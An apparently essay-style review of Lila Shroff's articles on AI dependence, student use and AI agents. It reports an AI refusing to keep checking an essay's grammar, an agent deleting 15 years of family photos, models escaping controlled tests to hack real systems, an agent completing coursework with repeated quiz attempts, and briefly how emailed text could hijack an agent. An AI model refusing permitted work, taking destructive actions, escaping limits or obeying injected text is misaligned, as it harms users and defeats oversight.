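### People who consult AI about nearly everything

In December 2025, Shroff wrote about people who can hardly stop using AI, though they are not in crisis. Briefly's *The People Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI* reproduces the opening of her article, about Tim Metz, a 44-year-old content marketer. He uses AI for up to eight hours a day, sometimes in six sessions at once, and asks it about his marriage, his children and whether the fruit in a shop is ripe. He fears a "Google Maps-ification" of his mind. Before Shroff interviewed him, he had Claude research her and predict her questions, and it got three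 right.

Metz also sent Claude photographs of a large tree near his house. Claude suggested sleeping elsewhere, so he and his family spent the night with a friend. Some branches fell, but the tree stayed up. Shroff presents this as a sign of his dependence, and Metz told her he would never have left the house without Claude's advice. The story does show how readily he acts on that advice, but leaving was defensible, because a night away is a minor inconvenience if there is even a slight chance of a tree coming through the roof.

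The nickname LLeMmings combines "LLM," short for large language model, with "lemmings," the rodents that in legend follow one another off cliffs. James Bedford, who works on AI in teaching at the University of New South Wales, noticed his own dependence when a woman on a train dropped an AirPod between the seats and his first impulse was to ask ChatGPT how to get it out. He gave up AI for a month and told Shroff it was like thinking for himself for the first time in a long while, but he went straight back to using it afterward.

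Broken House Company's *The rise of AI dependency* (2025) summarizes the rest of the article. Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist, told Shroff that thinking takes energy and that people naturally accept offers to avoid it. Carl Erik Fisher, an addiction psychiatrist, said that a chatbot always supplies an answer, so an anxious person never has to tolerate uncertainty. One young technology worker asked Claude how likely it was that her friends, who were out late, were safe. She knew it could not tell, but she wanted reassurance.

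The companies say they share the concern. Altman has said that some young people rely on ChatGPT too much, and OpenAI points to its break reminders and a study mode that guides learners instead of giving them answers. Anthropic has tried having Claude step in. When the educator Mike Kentz got defensive while rehearsing a presentation with Claude, it told him, "You're spiraling, and you need to chill out." But Claude also refused to keep helping someone who only wanted an essay's grammar checked. A chatbot that sees only text has trouble distinguishing compulsion from careful work, so stronger interventions will annoy many people who have no problem.

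Shroff's cases can't show how common such dependence is, because she looked for heavy users, and most of those she quotes think or write about AI for a living. Their decline is also self-reported.

### Studies of AI use and independent thinking

Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* gives a good answer to Metz's comparison with maps. It draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that people have always handed mental work to tools, starting with notches carved in bone. On this view, losing a skill matters only if a person still needs it when the tool is missing or wrong, so evidence of harm has to come from what people do in those situations.

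Surveys can't show whether using AI weakens critical thinking. Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking. Hackaday's *Why AI Usage May Degrade Human Cognition And Blunt Critical Thinking Skills* discusses a study by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, who asked 319 office workers about 936 tasks. Workers who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. Both results are correlations. People who dislike effortful thinking may simply use AI more, and a worker who trusts a tool on an easy task may be right not to check it.

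Research by OpenAI and MIT, covered in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, has the same problem. It linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and reduced socializing. In a four-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked longer.

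In the most famous experiment, Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 adults aged 18 to 39 write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that connectivity between brain regions was up to 55 percent lower in the ChatGPT group than in the group with no help. In a fourth session, participants who switched from ChatGPT to writing without help still showed reduced activity, which the researchers called "cognitive debt."

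The first result is causal but unsurprising, since people who hand over part of a task do less of it. The second result would matter more, but only 18 people came back for that session. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time, while the unaided group had already done so three times. Lack of practice could explain the difference without any lasting change in the brain.

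Two later studies come closer to Clark's test. Futurism's *AI Zombie Mode* describes one in which people who could use ChatGPT mostly chose to let it answer for them, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender." Across three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania secretly controlled whether the AI's answers were right. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Because the wrong answers were assigned at random, this shows that the AI caused the extra mistakes.

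In the other experiment, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues ran randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, participants who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. This is the best evidence for the kind of decline that Shroff's interviewees describe, although they have used AI for years rather than minutes. The trials also don't show how long the effect lasts. Bedford felt his thinking clear within a month, which suggests that the effect can fade, but this is one person's self-assessment.

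## Students, schools and the products AI companies sell

Eight months before her article on LLeMmings, Shroff wrote about how AI companies were recruiting students as customers. "The Gen Z Lifestyle Subsidy" came out in April 2025, as American colleges approached final exams. OpenAI was giving students two free months of ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month subscription. Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Elon Musk's xAI had also offered students free or heavily discounted access to their paid chatbots. An xAI employee wrote "Good luck with finals" when posting details of the company's deal.

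### Free chatbots at exam time

The free months gave students OpenAI's best models and a "deep research" tool that could turn hundreds of online sources into a report. An OpenAI vice president had written that February that college-aged Americans were already taking up ChatGPT more than any other group. In *AI companies are trying even harder to get students addicted*, forum member highplainsdem (2025) quotes Shroff's interview with Jaidyn-Marie Gambrell, a 22-year-old in Atlanta who had just asked ChatGPT whether to buy a McChicken. It advised against the sandwich, then suggested having it without mayonnaise or fries, which is what she ordered.

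Shroff compares the offers to the cheap rides, meals and fitness classes that start-ups sold to young city-dwellers in the 2010s, which people came to call the "Millennial lifestyle subsidy." Those customers got used to Uber and Lyft and kept using them after prices went up. She expects AI companies to try the same strategy. Students who learn to write essays and program with AI come to depend on it, and later they may pay for it.

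book plus blog's *为什么AI公司让你免费用聊天机器人*, a bilingual English lesson based on the article, includes her estimate of the cost. If 1 percent of America's roughly 20 million students accepted OpenAI's offer, 200,000 people would each receive $40 worth of service, or $8 million in all. This is the retail value, and OpenAI's real cost could be quite different. A student who would never have subscribed costs the company only the computing power behind the replies, while one who would have subscribed anyway costs it $40 in lost sales.

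Five companies were courting the same students in the same spring, and anyone can keep a second chatbot open in another tab. Uber's history doesn't resolve this problem with the loyalty argument. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Pam Dean, who started paying after reaching the limits on free use and now subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude rather than staying loyal to one. ChatGPT Plus still cost $20 a month that June, so subscribers had not yet faced a price rise like the one Uber's riders eventually did. OpenAI was instead limiting free users to ten messages every five hours with its default model before moving them to a weaker one.

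Most people accept the limits of the free version. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) cites OpenAI figures of more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18. These figures cover users of every age, so they don't show whether the student offers worked. OpenAI could show that by publishing how many students who took the free months were paying a year later.

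Shroff sees a different weakness in her comparison to Uber. Uber made it easier to get a car, but chatbots may disrupt much more. Students were using free ChatGPT to prepare for exams that were supposed to lead to jobs, while the companies giving it away were suggesting that those jobs would soon disappear.

The predictions have since become bolder. Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, reported that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, thought software engineers could go extinct that year. Companies still employ software engineers in December, though the work has changed a great deal. Shroff wrote in May 2026 that talk of AI replacing workers had so far been largely speculation, and that many analysts accused executives of "AI-washing," or blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. Such predictions can also help sell the product,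 because students who believe them have more reason to learn the tool employers will supposedly want.

### When an agent does the coursework

In "The AI Takeover of Education Is Just Getting Started" (August 2025), Shroff wrote that both students and instructors were using AI a lot. By the following spring, students could have AI do much more than write essays. "Is Schoolwork Optional Now?" (2026) reports on how AI agents had changed homework.

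An agent's language model writes a command, such as one to open a web page. Other software carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model then writes the next command based on everything so far, and the process repeats until the model writes that the task is finished. A chatbot can draft answers to a quiz, but an agent can also log in, find the quiz, fill it in and submit it.

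Shroff tested a bot called Einstein. According to its website, it would watch lectures, write papers and hand in homework for any student who supplied a login for Canvas, a widely used learning platform. She isn't a college student, so she enrolled in a free online statistics course. Einstein completed all eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour with a perfect score, though Shroff had barely read the course website.

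The score is weak evidence of how well Einstein can do statistics, because the bot took one of the quizzes 15 times. With that many attempts, someone who was guessing could make a lot of progress by changing one answer at a time. A supervised exam with a single attempt would be a much better test. But the important result for a teacher is that the course recorded perfect marks for someone who had learned nothing, and a weaker bot could have produced the same record with enough attempts.

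Advait Paliwal, Einstein's 22-year-old creator, told Shroff that he had released it to warn educators. Angry professors wrote to him, and he took it down after several cease-and-desist letters, including one from Canvas's parent company. He argued that someone else would have used the same technology and hidden it. He is probably right, since Einstein relied on abilities that general-purpose agents already had. One high schooler told Shroff he could hardly think of an assignment that AI couldn't do for him.

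The companies still make offers to students, and these now include agents. Anthropic pays students to run "Claude Builder Clubs," whose members get free access to Claude Code, and OpenAI offered college students $100 in credits for Codex, its programming agent. Shroff interviewed two of Anthropic's student ambassadors. Thor Warnken, who studies biology at the University of Florida, gives Claude his completed practice tests and has it look for patterns in his mistakes and write new problems that start easy and get harder. During large lectures, William Liu of Stanford asks it questions that might otherwise go unanswered. Shroff points out that both have a connection to the company, but these are sensible ways to study.

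She also covers teachers' use of AI. Canvas had introduced an agent for chores such as changing due dates, and Marc Watkins, who studies AI and education at the University of Mississippi, said an agent might next grade a class's essays and send every student personal comments in the 15 minutes he was out getting coffee. The same grading takes him 10 or 12 hours. He found the idea "really scary" because it threatens the relationship between teacher and student.

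If students' agents write the essays and teachers' agents grade them, the result is what the Modern Language Association has called "a fully automated loop." Some instructors now check a document's editing history to see whether a student typed the text or pasted it in, but students can use programs that imitate human typing. Natalie Lahr, a Barnard student who avoids AI, went to her college's writing center for help with an essay. She says the tutor pasted her prompt into Perplexity and gave her the outline it produced.

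### Evidence on learning, and the school bans

Shroff worries that students who hand over their work to AI will learn less. Harvard OEB's *When "Help" Becomes A Shortcut* (2025) describes a similar warning from Mandë Holford and Corinne Brenner of Killer Snails, an education technology company. Shroff also reports that most students expect heavier use of AI for classwork to do more harm to their critical thinking. Even so, the share of students from middle school up who said they used AI for homework rose by 14 percentage points between May and December 2025. One reason may be that a student who works unaided while classmates use AI agents may spend far longer on an assignment and get a lower grade.

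The research is thin for such a widespread practice. Education Week's November 2026 article "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple" described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, about 3 percent, could test cause and effect. The others have the same weakness as the surveys of AI use and critical thinking, and their results could be biased in either direction, because both struggling and ambitious students have reasons to use a chatbot.

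In the stronger studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them. Warnken used AI for practice problems, while Einstein does the work itself, so the review supports Shroff's worry about agents that complete assignments. But neither kind of use helped consistently, and the ambassadors' good experiences are weak evidence of what would happen if every student had Claude.

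In randomized trials by Liu and colleagues, people did worse on their own after about ten minutes with an AI assistant. This also fits her concern, but the trials can't show what happens over a four-year degree. To find that out, researchers would need to assign AI to some classes and not others for at least a year, then test everyone without it. They couldn't rely on homework grades, because AI can do the homework, as Einstein's perfect score shows.

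In September 2026, the country's two largest school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI without waiting for better evidence. New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Education Week covered both under the headline "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?" A month earlier, Google had turned Gemini on by default for many school accounts.

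A district can keep chatbots off its own computers and out of its lessons, which is useful if young children learn more by doing the work themselves. It has much less control over how teenagers use personal accounts at home, where most of the cheating Shroff describes would happen. New York's ban also doesn't cover high schools. Schools can do more to prevent cheating by having students complete graded work in class, on paper or under supervision. This would rule out some long research projects and take up class time.

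### What Shroff built with Claude Code

Shroff's article about homework has a worried tone, but three months earlier she had written with excitement about the same technology. *Claude Code: Move Over, ChatGPT*, from January 2026, covers the Anthropic agent that people in the technology industry had spent their winter holidays playing with. Anthropic had released it for programmers in early 2025, but people were also using it to book theater tickets, process returns and manage their finances.

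Shroff has no professional programming experience. Within minutes of installing Claude Code she had a new personal website, and within days she had at least a dozen projects, including a news feed based on her past reading. She connected the agent to her email, and it summarized unread messages and sent emails on her behalf. On the first night she stayed up until she had used up her usage allowance twice. A friend expected another ChatGPT, but after trying Claude Code told her that ChatGPT was like a mechanic who gives advice about a car, while Claude Code "actually fixed it."

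Shroff's lack of programming experience makes her a good tester of whether ordinary people can use Claude Code, but a poor judge of the code it writes. A website can look fine and still have a security hole that only a programmer would notice. Her article includes a better check by Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford. He gave Claude Code the raw data from one of his old papers on voting by mail, and in about an hour it reproduced his findings and wrote a new paper with charts and a literature review. Hall and a doctoral student who audited the result concluded that it had only a few minor errors, of the kind a person might make. This is impressive, though repeating a finished study is easier than designing a new one, and the published paper may have been in the model's training text.

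Shroff also reports that Claude Code got stuck on some complicated programming tasks and occasionally on simple ones. The writer Kelsey Piper said it was like a tireless genius 99 percent of the time and like a puppy that had ruined the couch the other 1 percent. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had also used it for espionage.

Boris Cherny, the Anthropic employee who created the tool, told Shroff that it had written about 10 percent of his code a year earlier and now wrote all of it. He saw early signs of "recursive self-improvement," in which AI models help make better AI models. Those figures cover only who writes the code, so Cherny could still be choosing what to build and rejecting bad attempts. But he also said that Claude had begun proposing what to build, which would be a bigger change if Claude did enough of it.

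This article is in some tension with her criticism the previous July of Altman's warning that criminals might trick OpenAI's new agent. An agent with access to her email could be tricked in much the same way, because a stranger's message becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next command. She could reasonably accept that risk for herself, but her readers might not know they were taking it.

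### Two different pictures of AI

In February 2026 Shroff argued in *The Post-Chatbot Era Has Begun*, which also ran as "AI Agents Are Taking America by Storm," that Americans live in "parallel AI universes." She contrasts people who know AI from ChatGPT, Google's search summaries and junk on social media with enthusiasts whose agents finish months of work in an afternoon. The divide is partly practical. Agents usually cost money, and Shroff ran hers from the terminal, a window for typed commands that she says looks like something a hacker uses in a movie.

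gu-log's *The Atlantic Declares* (2026), a blog post about the article, describes another of her experiments. She set up a team of three agents to report on the political views of Gen Z, with one searching the web, one analyzing data and one writing a briefing. She checked the information against the original sources because Claude Code can make things up, and she wrote her article herself.

In the piece, a venture capitalist asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's version for people who aren't programmers, to tidy his wife's desktop. It deleted 15 years of family photographs and then told him, "I made a mistake." If a chatbot had given him bad advice, the photographs would have stayed where they were until someone followed it. Agents also take many steps without a person watching. If each step went right 99 percent of the time and a single error spoiled the job, a 100-step task would succeed only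 37 percent of the time. Agents do better when they notice and fix their own errors, but they can't restore deleted files if nobody kept a copy.

Later reporting supports her description of the gap. By July 2026, nearly half of American adults used chatbots, mostly to look things up. Axios called users of programming agents "a fraction of that fraction," referring to people who pay for ChatGPT. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still contrasted a public that finds AI modestly useful with builders who fear it could destroy humanity.

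Shroff's explanation for the gap is less convincing. She writes that if ordinary people are confused about what AI can do, "Silicon Valley has only itself to blame," because its leaders talk about curing most cancers while others warn of human extinction, which makes a tool that handles spreadsheets sound dull. But ChatGPT became hugely popular amid the same talk. It was free and anyone who could type a message could use it, so the price and the need to use a terminal probably explain more of the gap than the way people talk about AI.

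Enthusiasts have gone much further with these tools since Shroff wrote. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a developer had used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in a different programming language in six days. Cherny, who works for Anthropic, the company that sells Claude, estimated that a human team would need about a year, which would make the agents about 60 times faster. Even if he was wrong by a factor of ten, the saving would be large. Checking code then became the slow part of the work at Anthropic, and the company gave that to teams of Claude agents too.

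Failures have also become more serious. In August, The Washington Post's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) examined incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of controlled tests and tried to hack real systems. The photographs were lost because an agent carried out an ordinary request badly, but these models escaped their developers' limits, so a user's caution and a good backup would not have been enough.

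### The backlash against AI companies

In May 2026, Shroff returned to the public's view of the AI industry with *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly*, which covers opposition from both ends of American politics. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, for example, both warn that AI threatens the working class. Some of the opposition had turned violent, with shootings and arson aimed at data-center projects and AI leaders. OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were trying to improve AI's image.

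She doubts that this will work. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told her that many Americans, judging by the past 20 years of technology, aren't convinced they will be among the winners. Shroff concludes that a company expecting new messaging to quiet the public has misunderstood the problem. She notes that AI had so far mostly helped the economy by lifting the stock market and driving growth, and asks readers to imagine the uproar if jobs really began to vanish.

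This complicates what she wrote in February, when she blamed the public's confusion on the way the industry talks. People could understand agents well and like them less as a result. Someone who has watched Claude Code do a week's work in an afternoon has much more reason to fear for an office job than someone who thinks AI is a clever search engine. If so, the companies could close the gap between her two universes and still make the backlash worse.
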